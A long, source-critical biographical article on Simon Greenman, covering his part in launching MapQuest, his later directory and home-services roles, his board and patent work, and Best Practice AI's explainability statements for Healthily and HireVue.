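# Simon Greenman: from MapQuest to Best Practice AI

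## Education, consulting and the creation of MapQuest, to 1998

Simon Greenman is a British technology executive who helped launch MapQuest, a website that gave the public free street maps from February 1996, and later co-founded Best Practice AI, a London consultancy. Most of the public information about his career comes from interviews with him and biographies that he or his firm wrote. Their accounts of the MapQuest years can be partly checked against MapQuest.com's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1999), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and the recollections of James Killick, a former colleague who writes the mapping blog Map Happenings.

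### From Sussex to Lancaster, Pennsylvania

Greenman has a BA in Computing and AI from the University of Sussex, according to Best Practice AI. The firm gives no years for the degree, but its timeline has a 1989 entry headed "First AI Program", about writing a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units). The entry doesn't name the programmer. If it was Greenman, this was probably student work, since his earliest dated job began in 1990. He told Chelsea Magnant in Brunswick Review's *A Road Map for AI* that he and his fellow students "kind of believed in the science fiction vision" of AI, and that they were then disappointed by the technology many times.

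In 1990 Greenman was at Andersen Consulting, now Accenture. That job and a youthful interest in geography led him to GeoSystems, a small company in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that prepared maps for CD-ROMs. He has said he was working in Lancaster by 1995, but not exactly when he moved there.

GeoSystems grew out of two older businesses. The larger was a map department at R.R. Donnelley, the Chicago printer. Killick writes that Donnelley couldn't keep its expensive colour presses busy, so it offered to make road maps for oil companies to give away at filling stations. Publishers of textbooks, encyclopedias and atlases then placed orders too. In 1967 Donnelley set up a separate map division in Lancaster, near one of its printing plants. The division drew maps for any paying customer, unlike Rand McNally, the best-known American map company, which mostly drew them for its own atlases. By the late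 1970s the division had 25 staff and an archive of 75,000 maps, according to *Wrong Merger, Wrong Direction* (Smith, 2025).

The other business was Spatial Data Sciences, a software start-up. Tech Launch Arizona's *MapQuest Founder Helps Arizona Startups Chart Routes to Success* (2019) recounts that Barry Glick, who had a doctorate in geography, founded it in 1988. Glick wanted to build a trip planner and needed highway maps and money. In 1990 he pitched the idea to Rand McNally, which turned it down, and to Donnelley, which agreed to a joint venture. Donnelley bought out his company's share about a year later. By 1994 Donnelley wanted to concentrate on printing again. Glick and others persuaded its management that the mapping business would grow faster with venture capital, and Donnelley spun off the cartographers and programmers together as GeoSystems Global Corporation, with Glick as chief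 executive. Donnelley kept a stake until May 1998.

Before the web, GeoSystems sold maps and mapping software to other companies to use in their own products. Its customers included most of the big regional phone companies, which wanted electronic yellow pages, and the car-hire firm Hertz, which wanted kiosks that gave drivers directions. In December 1992, GeoSystems announced that it would license its maps and navigation technology to Strategic Mapping, a software company, for a program aimed at business travellers (GeoSystems, 1992). It also built a Fodor's travel guide for the Newton, Apple's early handheld computer. According to Purohit's *On the map*, the guide had searchable maps of eight American cities and could give street-by-street directions to a hotel or restaurant.

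It was a modest business, with revenue of $14.1 million in 1995. Of that, $11.0 million came from cartography and none came from consumers.

### Putting the maps online

Greenman traces the website to an internet conference in New York in 1995. He told Brunswick Review that he "came raving back" to Lancaster and urged his colleagues to try the internet with their maps. Killick doesn't credit any one person with the idea. He says people at GeoSystems noticed the excitement around Yahoo and Netscape and decided to gamble on a consumer site funded by advertising. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but Killick can't confirm Greenman's part in the decision first-hand because, according to the registration statement, he joined the company only in January 1996.

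The working name was WebMapper. Just before the launch, another company trademarked it, so GeoSystems ran a hurried internal competition for a replacement. The winning entry, MapQuest, came from the wife of Perry Evans, the vice president of sales and marketing.

Greenman remembers working through the night and turning the site on at 7 a.m. on 5 February 1996. Killick gives the same date. Purohit gives 6 February, and the company wrote only "February 1996" when it described its history to investors. 5 February seems more likely because two former employees agree on it, though neither cites a document from that week.

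GeoSystems hadn't advertised the site, but within days it had more visitors than the machines could handle and "basically keeled over", as Greenman put it. Killick describes one of the larger rooms in the office filling up with folding tables, stacked servers and tangled cable, while MapQuest used most of the internet capacity of a town of about 50,000 people. The company then opened an office in Denver and moved the servers there.

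The accounts disagree more substantially about what those first visitors could do. Smith and Purohit both say the original site had a directions tool, called TripQuest, alongside its maps. Killick denies this, writing that at launch MapQuest could only draw a static map for a US address. He says turn-by-turn directions came later and brought another jump in traffic.

Killick is probably right. He had started work the month before, so he saw this part for himself. Greenman's story about showing off the new site also involves only a map. He would ask people for the address where they were born, and the site would show a crude, pixelated map with a cross on it. The screenshots that Smith and Killick reproduce both date from 1997, and Killick says he has none from the launch. Later writers may have mistaken the 1997 site for the original one.

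Despite its popularity, the consumer site earned only $140,000 in 1996, out of total company revenue of $19.6 million. Selling the same service to other businesses was more promising, and GeoSystems began doing so online in the third quarter of that year. A retailer such as The Sharper Image could put a map for each of its shops on its own website. Smith, citing a 1996 *Computerworld* article, gives the price as $6,000 to $20,000, depending on the package.

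### How it worked, and whether it was AI

Best Practice AI describes MapQuest as "one of the internet's first AI-enabled consumer products" and as an early consumer brand that used AI "at scale". Whether those descriptions are fair depends on the three main tasks the software performed.

The first job is to turn an address into a point. A computer stores a street as a series of segments, each running from one junction to the next, with coordinates for both ends. Street files of the period typically also recorded the range of house numbers on each side of a segment. The program splits the typed address into its parts, finds the segment whose range includes the house number, and then assumes that the houses are evenly spaced. If the numbers run from *a* to *b*, house *n* lies at this fraction of the way along:

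(*n* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Suppose a visitor is looking for number 150 on a block numbered from 100 to 198. The fraction is 50/98, or about 51%, so if the block is 200 metres long, the program puts its cross 102 metres from the low-numbered end. This estimate can be poor. If the last house is really number 160 and the houses are evenly spaced, number 150 is about 83% of the way along, at 167 metres. The cross is then 65 metres out, though a driver would still find the right street.

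Next the program drew the map. It selected the roads, water and place names inside a rectangle around the point, made a picture of them, and sent it to the visitor's browser. To see a little further east, the visitor had to request a new picture, which was slow on a dial-up connection. By 1999 the company had spread this work over several servers, each with a full copy of the software and data. It licensed most of the street data from outside suppliers.

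Finding a route is the hardest of the three jobs. The program treats the road network as a set of junctions joined by links, and each link has a cost in miles or minutes. The classic method, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the starting point and always extends the cheapest route found so far, until it reaches the destination. On a large map that wastes a lot of effort on roads that lead the wrong way. A refinement from 1968, called A* (pronounced "A star"), ranks each partial route by

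*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the cost so far and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come. For distances, the straight line to the destination will do as the estimate. Provided that *h* never overstates the true remaining cost, the route that comes out is still the cheapest one.

The A* algorithm came from a robotics project at the Stanford Research Institute, and AI courses in the 1980s taught such methods under the heading of "search". Someone with Greenman's degree could therefore call a route finder AI in the sense he had learned.

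The trouble is that the label has to cover the whole product, and it doesn't do so very well. If Killick is right, the site that opened in February 1996 had no route finder. It looked up addresses, did a small sum and drew pictures. Even in January 1999, long after directions had arrived, the company delivered 70.3 million maps that month against 13.5 million sets of driving directions. In the pages on technology in the registration statement, MapQuest.com described its drawing software, its data and its servers, named no routing method, and never used the words "artificial intelligence". (This was early 1999, when a company about to sell internet shares had every reason to mention anything impressive.)

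There is also no sign that MapQuest used machine learning, meaning software that improves by finding patterns in data. A company director reading a consultancy's website today is likely to take "AI" to mean machine learning. Calling the directions feature "AI-enabled" is therefore defensible on a 1980s definition but misleading for most readers today. The firm also claims that its founders have built with AI "since before it was called AI", which can't be right for Greenman, because his degree had AI in its title.

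### Co-founder of what?

Greenman's biographies regularly call him a co-founder of MapQuest. Best Practice AI says he co-founded it in 1996, and *Simon Greenman*, a guest profile from the online radio network VoiceAmerica, also calls him a co-founder. Glick and Evans have each been called its founder too. Tech Launch Arizona, the University of Arizona office where Glick went to work in 2019, introduced him as the "MapQuest founder", and eWeek used the title for Evans in *MapQuest Founder Chases Local Search Crown*. TechSpot's account of the creation of GeoSystems names Glick, Chris Heivly and Evans, but not Greenman.

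Two accounts other than Greenman's own biographies give him a prominent place. Greg Sterling, in Search Engine Land's *A eulogy for Mapquest*, writes that the mapping division left Donnelley "under the leadership of Perry Evans and Simon Greenman, among others". Sterling doesn't mention Glick, who was the chief executive, so it's hard to rely on the sentence for who ran what in 1994. Killick lists twelve people as key to the site's development, launch and early success, including Greenman, Glick and Evans but not Heivly. The list is alphabetical, and Killick apologises in advance to anyone he has forgotten.

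Much of this disagreement arises because "MapQuest" can mean either the service or the company. The service began in 1996, and about a dozen people have some claim to have started it. The company already existed as GeoSystems, which Donnelley had spun off in 1994 from businesses dating back to 1967 and 1988, and it took the name MapQuest.com only in February 1999. If the company had a founder in the usual sense, it was Glick. Tech Launch Arizona's biography of him, *Barry Glick*, traces the line from his start-up through the acquisition and spin-off to the website. The World Economic Forum makes the distinction correctly in its author's note to Greenman's *Governments must build trust in AI to fight COVID-19*, which calls him "the co-founder of the MapQuest service".

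His rank inside the company is harder to establish. Neither Killick nor the registration statement gives him a job title, and his own biographies call him only "co-founder". An unsigned online history says he worked in a four-man team in Denver with Evans, Chris Fanjoy and Harry Grout, and led the development of the geographical tools, but it cites no source for this. All four men are on Killick's list, and the job would have suited a computing graduate.

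The registration statement does not list Greenman among the company's executives, key employees or large shareholders, but he had left by then, so his absence means little. Evans and Glick had also left, yet the company disclosed the terms of their departures and nothing similar for Greenman. Companies have to report such dealings with their senior officers, so he was probably just below that level.

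Given this evidence, it is reasonable to call him a co-founder of the service, but only Sterling's sentence and Greenman's own biographies support calling him a co-founder of the company.

### Leaving, and what became of MapQuest

Greenman left in 1998 and later took an MBA at Harvard Business School. He gave Brunswick Review no reason for leaving, but the company was unsettled. It had spent heavily on the internet in 1997 and lost $7.6 million that year. Over the following winter it cut staff, marketing and product development while it rethought its strategy. Evans had resigned in September 1997. Glick followed in June 1998, and in August the board hired Michael Mulligan from American Express as chief executive. Killick mentions that several of the founding members left during 1998 but doesn't say why.

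So Greenman missed the flotation. MapQuest.com filed for it in February 1999. Tech Launch Arizona mistakes this filing for the flotation, but InternetNews' *MapQuest.com Starts IPO Journey*, written days later, describes the share sale as still to come. Trading began on 4 May, and the price rose 49% on the first day. On 22 December AOL, then the dominant American internet provider, agreed to buy the company for stock worth about $1.1 billion. By mid-January a fall in AOL's share price had reduced that to about $785 million.

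Google Maps launched in February 2005, with maps that users could drag around the screen. MapQuest still led that September, when 71% of visitors to mapping sites used it and 25% used Google, according to figures in HeraldNet's *MapQuest holding its course*. Google took the lead in 2009. In 2019, Verizon, which had acquired MapQuest along with AOL, sold it to the advertising company System1 for a sum too small to require a filing.

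Killick blames the decline on AOL, which he says wanted pages to put advertisements on and neglected the product. He had warned managers that about 98% of the map data came from outside suppliers, so a rival could license the same data and build something better. Sterling thinks Google's control of search also mattered. In 2007 Google removed the links to competing map sites from the top of its results and sent people searching for local places to its own maps.

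Greenman told Brunswick Review that MapQuest "was out-innovated, out-distributed very quickly", though he added that he wasn't there at the time. The speed of the decline surprised him, as the scale of the early success had. Google Maps opened nine years after MapQuest and overtook it in about four. "Within half a generation", he said, MapQuest was "sort of a brand from American antiquity".

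## Directories, home services, investing and board work, 1998 to 2024

After MapQuest, Greenman worked mostly for companies that sold advertising or customer leads to local businesses, and from 2012 he also advised investors in start-ups. The fullest list of his jobs comes from Champions Speakers, an agency that takes bookings for his talks. The list is in effect his own CV, and it gives the year he started each job but not the year he left.

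| Start | Post |
|---|---|
| 1999 | General manager, Local Matters (local search) |
| 2001 | Interim chief operating officer, Asterand Bioscience (human tissue for medical research) |
| 2002 | Interim vice president of marketing and business development, Merkle (direct marketing) |
| 2003 | Interim strategy and product management, AOL |
| 2004 | Senior vice president, internet, Dex Media (yellow pages) |
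| 2007 | Managing director of online, European Directories (yellow pages) |
| 2012 | Adviser and venture partner, DN Capital (venture capital) |
| 2013 | Chief executive, HomeAdvisor Europe (home repairs) |
| 2013 | Co-chair, Harvard Business School Alumni Angels of London |
| 2016 | Interim chief executive, MutualArt (art-market information) |
| 2016 | Chief marketing and digital officer, Bowers & Wilkins USA (loudspeakers) |
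| 2018 | AI expert in residence, Seedcamp (venture capital) |
| 2019 | Board adviser, Seldon (machine-learning software) |
| 2021 | Non-executive director, Checkit (workplace monitoring) |

When Greenman worked at AOL, the company already owned MapQuest, having completed the purchase in 2000, according to Tech Launch Arizona. His biographies don't connect the AOL job with MapQuest.

The Harvard MBA is missing from the list and hard to date. Greenman may have taken it before MapQuest rather than after leaving in 1998. *The great potential of AI for the entrepreneurial business* (Reed, 2018), a feature for the University of Sussex, places the MBA before MapQuest. The Champions Speakers dates leave room for that order, since they have him joining Accenture in 1990 and the MapQuest business in 1994. (Champions Speakers also gives his job title there, vice president of technology and products,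 which his other biographies omit.) A two-year course after 1998 would probably have overlapped with Local Matters. The earlier date therefore looks more likely, though neither source gives a year of graduation.

### The trouble with yellow pages

Yellow-pages publishers delivered a book of local businesses free to every home and charged the businesses for space in it. A plumber had few better places to advertise, so the money came in year after year, which appealed to private equity firms. Two American firms, Carlyle and Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe, agreed to buy the directories of the phone company Qwest for $7.05 billion. Carlyle's James Attwood said investors would benefit from "stable, predictable cash flows". The deal closed in two parts, in November 2002 and September 2003, and the business became Dex Media. Carlyle called the deal the largest American buyout since 1989.

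Buyers of this kind typically borrow much of the price and have the company repay it from its profits. This works as long as profits hold up, but if customers leave, the company still owes the same amount.

Readers were already leaving printed directories. *Yellow pages yellowing and heading for the recycling bin*, from the education site tutor2u, reports a European survey in which the share of people who would turn first to the printed yellow pages fell from 57% in 2005 to 51% a year later, while the share who would go online rose from 20% to 24%. The Irish Times' *'Golden Pages' holding firm files for US bankruptcy* reports that the directories group Truvo told an American bankruptcy court in 2010 that use of its books had been falling by up to 25% a year in key markets.

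In 2008 the Dutch competition authority, the NMa, examined a merger between the country's two main directory publishers, one of which belonged to European Directories. The NMa's *Green light to acquisition Yellow Pages Netherlands by De Telefoongids* reports that few advertisers said they would move from one book to the other if prices rose, but a substantial number would consider other media, including online media, or stop advertising in both books. Google sent the NMa its own views on the merger, which suggests that directories now faced competition online.

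The obvious remedy was to sell the same plumber an online advertisement, but online advertising was much less profitable. The Tell It to Al column *Buying Dying Phone Books* puts internet margins at a fraction of those in print. If a publisher kept 50 cents of every print dollar as profit and 20 cents of every online dollar, it would need $2.50 of new online sales to replace the profit from each dollar of print sales it lost.

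ClickZ's *Yellow Pages Making Quick Shift Online, Says Report* covers an optimistic study of the industry and its argument that new media change old ones without killing them. European Business Review's *Phonebook firm sells for $2.2bn* (2005) reports that a group led by Australia's Macquarie Bank paid €1.8 billion for the business that became European Directories. The group also said that directories had adapted well to digital formats. Greenman's job at both Dex Media and European Directories was to help directories adapt to those formats.

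### Dex Media and European Directories

Greenman had been at Dex Media for about two years when R.H. Donnelley, a directories company in Cary, North Carolina, finished buying it in early 2006. R.H. Donnelley named him senior vice president of digital strategy, innovation and products, one of eight executives under the chief executive. The merged company published more than 600 directories, with a total circulation of 73 million, and had annual revenue of more than $2.5 billion. Its online products included city guides and search sites such as DexOnline, but the company didn't say how much of its revenue came from them.

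Best Practice AI's *Our Team* says Dex Media "completed a $10B M&A for Carlyle and Welsh Carson". That figure is rounded up from the roughly $9.5 billion reported by the buyer, R.H. Donnelley, which included the Dex Media debt it took on. Dex Media's shareholders received cash and shares worth about $4.2 billion. Greenman's place on the new management team shows that he was senior, but it isn't evidence that he worked on the deal.

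BIA's *Speakers*, a page of conference biographies, lists Greenman as head of online for "Dex Media / R.R. Donnelley", but the company that bought Dex Media was R.H. Donnelley. R.R. Donnelley, the Chicago printer that spun off GeoSystems, was a separate company and MapQuest's former parent. The biography could therefore give the false impression that Greenman had gone back to it. The names are similar because Reuben H. Donnelley, who started the directories business, was a son of the printer's founder.

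In 2007 he moved to European Directories, a looser group of national publishers that traded under their own names and ran their own daily business. In 2010 it had 4,750 staff and more than 700,000 customers in eight territories, from Finland to Gibraltar, according to The Independent's *Debt accord set to ease European Directories deal*. A head of online at group level would have had to work through all the national publishers.

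A figure from June 2012 indicates how far the change had gone by the end of his time there. The group's chief executive, Toon Bouten, said that De Telefoongids, its Dutch company, was getting half its revenue from online activities and wanted to reach more than 80%. inct's *Erik Hoekstra van VNU naar Telefoongids* (2012), which quotes Bouten, doesn't mention Greenman. A high online share isn't necessarily a sign of success, because it can rise just because print sales fall. If print sales drop from 80 to 30 while online sales grow from 20 to 30, half the revenue is online and the company has shrunk by 40%.

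Both companies had more debt than they could carry. R.H. Donnelley filed for bankruptcy in May 2009, as BillsBills (2010) recounts, about two years after Greenman had left. It emerged as Dex One, and The Irish Times cites it as another example of a publisher whose online growth couldn't make up for the decline in print. European Directories restructured twice. The second time, it cut its debt by €631 million to €262 million, or from 9.6 times annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation to 2.8 times, according to GlobalCapital's *European Directories cuts €631m of debt as Triton takes majority stake*. Those ratios imply earnings of roughly €93 million a year, so the business was still making money, but far too little for what it had borrowed. It would be unfair to blame Greenman, an online executive, for the debt, and there isn't the evidence to credit him with the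 online growth.

Biographies give Greenman different titles for these years. BIA calls him "Head of Online" at both companies, while Best Practice AI calls him "Chief Digital Officer" and says he did the job for more than ten years. Checkit says "nearly ten years" in *Appointment of Non-Executive Director* (2021), a stock exchange announcement about his later board post. He could have done it for nine years at most, from 2004 to early 2013, so Checkit's figure is closer. R.H. Donnelley's wording is the safest for his American job because the company published it while he held the post. "Chief Digital Officer" looks like a later summary of both posts.

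### HomeAdvisor Europe

Greenman became chief executive of HomeAdvisor Europe in early 2013, according to BIA. The company was the European arm of an American home-repairs site owned by the internet group IAC and previously called ServiceMagic. Champions Speakers calls the company ANGI Homeservices Europe, but HomeAdvisor says ANGI Homeservices was created in 2017, after Greenman had left.

The customers were much the same as before. HomeAdvisor sold to plumbers, builders and electricians, the people who filled the yellow pages. What it sold them was different:

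1. A householder describes a job on the site, for example a leaking roof, and says where it is.
2. The site passes the request to tradespeople who do that work in the area.
3. Those who are interested reply with quotes.
4. The householder compares the quotes and reads reviews from earlier customers, then hires someone and can add a review afterwards.

Directory advertisers paid for a year's space and hoped it would bring in calls, while HomeAdvisor charged tradespeople for introductions to people who already wanted work done. HomeAdvisor could also publish reviews, which tutor2u says directories didn't dare do because their income came from advertisers.

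By October 2016 HomeAdvisor owned the market leaders in France (Travaux.com) and the Netherlands (Werkspot), and the third-largest site in Italy (Instapro). That month it agreed to buy control of MyHammer, the German leader. KBB's *IAC’s HomeAdvisor Acquires German Home Services Marketplace MyHammer* (2016) names Jeff Kip as chief executive of the international business. Greenman had probably left by then, after about three years, since he lists himself as starting at MutualArt and Bowers & Wilkins in 2016. The purchases of MyHammer and, in 2017, the British site MyBuilder therefore took place under Kip. The European business later took the name Instapro Group.

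HomeAdvisor expected about 60,000 tradespeople to use its European brands, including MyHammer, in 2016, and householders to post nearly two million jobs worth more than €4 billion. That averages about €2,000 a job and 33 jobs per tradesperson, though not every posting leads to paid work. These totals can't be used to measure Greenman's performance, because they include MyHammer, which HomeAdvisor bought after his tenure. Neither his biographies nor HomeAdvisor's announcements contain sales or profit figures for Europe under his management.

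Craig Smith was the most senior person responsible for business abroad, and Greenman presumably reported to him. ServiceMagic had made Smith chief executive of its international arm (ServiceMagic, 2011), and he still held that position in July 2015, according to HomeAdvisor's *Executive Team*.

### Investing and advice

DN Capital, a venture capital firm that backed the music-recognition service Shazam, took Greenman on as a venture partner in 2012. A venture partner typically helps a firm find and judge investments without being a full partner. He soon became an adviser instead; BIA was already describing the partnership as over while he was running HomeAdvisor Europe. DN Capital lists him as "Industry Advisor" on one version of its website and "Venture Partner" on another. Neither version names a company he helped the firm choose.

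From 2018 he was an AI expert in residence at Seedcamp, a fund that invests in very young companies. Seedcamp (2023) dates its first machine-learning investments to 2012, so the firm already knew the field when he joined. Champions Speakers' biography of him, written in late 2023 or 2024, describes the role in the past tense.

Greenman's longest connection with start-ups seems to be with the Harvard Business School Alumni Angels of London, former students who pool their money to invest in private companies, according to Angels Partners' *Harvard Business School Angels of London*. He sat on the screening committee, which presumably sifted the applicants, and later became the group's co-chair or co-president.

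The podcast notes for End of the Chain's *Imagination is the Limit of AI* credit him with "over 100 investments" in start-ups. This is hard to accept as a personal total and may well be the angel group's. The same sentence mentions his role with the group, and his firm's biography calls him only an angel investor, though the firm had every reason to include such a number.

### Checkit

Greenman's directorship at Checkit is the best documented job of his career. Checkit sells automated monitoring systems to businesses, and its shares trade on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. On 7 June 2021 it appointed Greenman, then 53, as a non-executive director, a board member who oversees management but doesn't run the business. He held 2,000 shares and was to join the audit and remuneration committees on 1 July.

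AIM's rules required Checkit to disclose Greenman's other directorships over the previous five years. It listed two current ones, at Digital Innovators Ltd and at his consultancy, and no former ones. His interim posts at MutualArt and Bowers & Wilkins must therefore have ended before June 2016 or not included a formal directorship.

He later chaired the audit committee, which checks a company's accounts and deals with its outside auditors. He resigned on 4 December 2024. Checkit's *Board Change* (2024) gives no reason other than "the completion of three years' service", although he had served for nearly three and a half. The chairman, Keith Daley, thanked him on behalf of the board.

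### The surgical-tray patent

In March 2022, Greenman wrote on his firm's website that the firm was working with ORtelligence, an American company that makes software for operating theatres, on a "patented, computer-vision app" (Greenman, 2022, *How can AI be used to help identify surgical trays*). Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists him as one of three inventors on the patent, US 11,769,320, with Timothy Donnelly and Piotr Banasinski. TREA's *Timothy Donnelly* shows that the patent belongs to ORtelligence.

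Surgical instruments arrive in trays, and a missing one can delay an operation. The system photographs a tray and uses a neural network to identify its type. It then looks up which instruments should be on that type of tray, compares them with the instruments it can recognise, and displays which are present and which are missing.

Training such a network normally takes many labelled photographs. The inventors instead started with a synthetic three-dimensional model of each instrument and generated at least 100 random two-dimensional pictures from it. Because each picture is generated from the model of a known instrument, nobody has to label it by hand.

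"Patented" was premature, though. The dates in the European Patent Office's *Systems and Methods for Dynamic Identification of a Surgical Tray* (2024) show that ORtelligence filed a preliminary American application a year before the full one, which it filed only nine days before Greenman's post. The patent was granted on 26 September 2023, eighteen months after he wrote. ORtelligence already held two other patents when he wrote, but they cover the management of surgical procedures, and Greenman's description matches the later one.

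Even so, the patent is better evidence of technical work in AI than anything in his biographies. Under American law, only people who contributed to the idea itself count as inventors, which rules out a consultant who only gave business advice. Champions Speakers lists him as ORtelligence's head of AI and chief technology officer from 2020, a role he held through Best Practice AI.

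## Best Practice AI and its explainability statements, 2018 to 2026

Greenman founded Best Practice AI with Tim Gordon. The company was incorporated on 17 April 2018 and is registered as a management consultancy, according to its Companies House entry, *Best Practice Artificial Intelligence Limited*. Greenman was a director of the company when he joined Checkit's board in 2021. *Best Practice AI*, a listing from the business-data service Endole, appears to class the company as "micro", which normally means about ten staff at most.

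### The firm and its library

Gordon had worked at the Financial Times and Boston Consulting Group, and was chief executive of the Liberal Democrats from 2012 to 2017. According to Best Practice AI, its founders started the firm because too many AI projects focus on technology "rather than human judgment, leadership, and governance" and fail as a result. The firm advises boards, so this explanation also suits its business.

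By 2026 Best Practice AI was selling strategy, software delivery, governance and training to boards and senior executives. It names clients including the World Economic Forum, the carpet maker Brintons, the law firm Fox Williams and the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, but doesn't describe its work for most of them.

Greenman's title depends on where one looks. Press releases from 2021 and 2022 call him a partner. On the firm's website in 2026 he is "Founder & Managing Partner" on the home page and "Co-Founder", alongside Gordon, on the team page. (Head of AI and chief technology officer was his title at ORtelligence.)

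The firm also runs a public library that, by its own count, holds more than 600 AI use cases and 1,100 case studies. A use case is normally a general application, such as spotting faulty parts on a production line, while a case study describes one organisation that tried it. Visitors can browse by industry and business function, and each use case has a score for the effort involved, so a manager can look for the easier projects in their own field. The firm also uses the library in client work. It has called the library the world's largest of its kind, without offering a comparison to support this.

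### What the law asks for

The firm's most distinctive product is the AI Explainability Statement, a public document in which a company explains why, when and how a product uses AI, what data it uses and how people oversee it. The firm had already worked with Jacob Turner, a barrister at Fountain Court Chambers, on compliance. They launched an AI "healthcheck" service in January 2020, according to Best Practice AI's *Press releases and media coverage*.

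The legal background is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which exists in EU and UK versions. Four of its articles matter here:

- Articles 13 and 14 set out what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data, either directly or from someone else.
- Article 15 lets people ask what an organisation is doing with their data.
- Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as automatically refusing someone a loan.

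When a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences for the person. Companies had a new reason to take these requirements seriously in March 2021, when an Amsterdam court ordered the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola to disclose data they used to assign work and deduct earnings.

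The GDPR doesn't require a document called an explainability statement. The statements follow guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. In *The basics of explaining AI*, the two bodies describe that guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. HireVue, an American company that sells software for interviewing job applicants, published its statement voluntarily, according to its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga (2022). In *Hirevue’s AI Explainability Statement, An HR industry first*, she also calls the statements a "component" of the GDPR, which overstates the position.

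The company that owns the product supplies most of the content. Zuloaga recalls that HireVue's staff answered long, structured questions from Best Practice AI about their design principles, data, measurement of bias and treatment of candidates. Outside reviewers then helped turn the answers into a plain explanation, and the process took about a year. The outside team flags any gaps it finds in the company's procedures so that they can be improved later. The company publishes the result on its own website and is supposed to revise it as the product changes.

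### Healthily

Healthily, a London company founded in 2013, has an app that asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible causes and next steps. In *From Symptom Checkers to Smart Chatbots*, its chief technology officer, Andre Ribeiro, describes a system that uses Bayesian inference, a method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in.

Suppose that among 1,000 similar users, 100 have a cold and ten have flu, so a cold is ten times as likely as flu. If 10% of the users with colds and 90% of those with flu have a fever, then ten users with colds and nine with flu have one. A user who reports a fever is therefore almost as likely to have flu as a cold.

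Healthily prepared its statement with Best Practice AI, Turner and Minesh Tanna of the law firm Simmons & Simmons. It then sent the text to the ICO for comments, according to The Global Legal Post's *Simmons & Simmons and Fountain Court advise on 'world first' AI explainability*. Healthily published the statement on 20 September 2021. It is a list of questions and answers about why the company uses AI, how the symptom checker works, and how the company built, tests and updates the checker.

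Healthily (2021) announced this as the first AI Explainability Statement "to have been reviewed by" the ICO. An ICO spokesperson said, more cautiously, that Healthily had received feedback, that "the published Statement reflects that input" and that no earlier statement had received "consideration from a regulator". The ICO welcomed the statement as an example of how to apply the guidance, but didn't vouch for the statement's accuracy, the symptom checker's medical advice or Healthily's compliance with the law.

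Commenting on a text also involves much less than an ICO audit. The ICO's auditors read a company's policies, interview its staff and inspect design documents and system specifications. They then assess whether the company complies with data protection law, as ICO (2024) explains. Nobody involved with Healthily has described anything like that. The ICO did review the statement and evidently liked the idea, but its review didn't amount to approving the product or certifying the document. When Simmons & Simmons advertised a webinar on the subject with the ICO taking part, it more accurately wrote that the statement had received "input".

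The government was even less involved. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, an online collection of methods for checking AI systems, in June 2023. The collection includes *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker*, which Best Practice AI wrote itself and which refers to Healthily only as a consumer digital healthcare company. A notice in the portfolio says that inclusion "does not represent a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation". Best Practice AI nevertheless says on its website that GOV.UK "cited" its work "as best practice", which the notice contradicts.

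### HireVue

HireVue's statement is much more detailed, and its figures make it easier to judge. HireVue published it on 31 March 2022, with Best Practice AI, Simmons & Simmons and Turner as co-authors. HireVue (2022) announced that the ICO had reviewed this statement too, but quoted nobody from the regulator.

Applicants record answers to a few interview questions and usually play two or three short games, which takes 15 to 25 minutes in all. HireVue scores the spoken answers in three steps:

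1. Software from another company, Rev.ai, turns the speech into text.
2. A language model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A scoring model converts those numbers into a rating for one competency, such as adaptability, on a scale from novice to expert.

HireVue says the scoring uses only the applicant's words and ignores facial expressions, surroundings and tone of voice. Two or three trained human raters marked each answer the models learned from.

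HireVue published a second version of the statement in 2024 and a third in 2025. The original *Explainability Statement* is still available, so readers can compare it with the *2025 Explainability Statement*.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings used to train the interview models | About 125,000 | 99,411 |
| Trained raters | About 30 | About 60 |
| Average correlation with expert ratings | 0.66 | 0.69 |
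| Applicant records sampled for bias checks | Over 500,000 | Over 900,000 |
| Transcription errors by accent | 12% to 22% | No figures |
| Transcription errors by ethnicity | No figures | 7% to 10% |
| Right to opt out of AI scoring | Not described | Yes |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the software ranked and spaced the answers exactly as the raters did. Squaring 0.69 shows that the two sets of scores share about 48% of their variation. That is fairly close agreement for a judgement of this kind, and HireVue says it matches or beats published research. But the figure measures agreement with raters HireVue trained, not how well people did the job once hired.

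The accent figures matter because the score depends entirely on the transcript. In the 2022 version, HireVue reported that Rev.ai got 12% of words wrong for Canadian speakers and 22% for speakers from China. Rival services did worse, at 17% and 45%, but an applicant may still be at a disadvantage if Rev.ai gets more than one word in five wrong. In the 2025 version, HireVue says only that it tested accents and that Rev.ai beat its rivals.

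For bias, HireVue applies several statistical tests, including the "four-fifths rule" used by American regulators. This compares the rates at which different groups pass:

lowest pass rate / highest pass rate ≥ 0.8

If 60% of men pass, for example, at least 48% of women should pass. When a model fails this test, HireVue looks for the features responsible. Its 2022 example is the word "aggressive", which might help predict a drive for results but which men might use more often. HireVue says that reducing the word's weight narrows the gap without much loss of accuracy.

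HireVue runs these checks before an employer starts using a model and usually once a year afterwards, but it can do the later checks only if the employer supplies data on applicants' sex, age and ethnicity. The training sample also has limits for British or older applicants, because 75% of it came from North America and 9% from Europe, and 85% of the people in it were under 40.

HireVue is less forthcoming with individual applicants. In the main text of the 2022 statement, it promises them clear feedback on "where they scored well and badly", but in an appendix it says that candidates are not told whether they scored low, average or high on a competency, and that the wording is always positive. A rejected applicant therefore gets a good general account of how the system works but little idea of why it marked them down.

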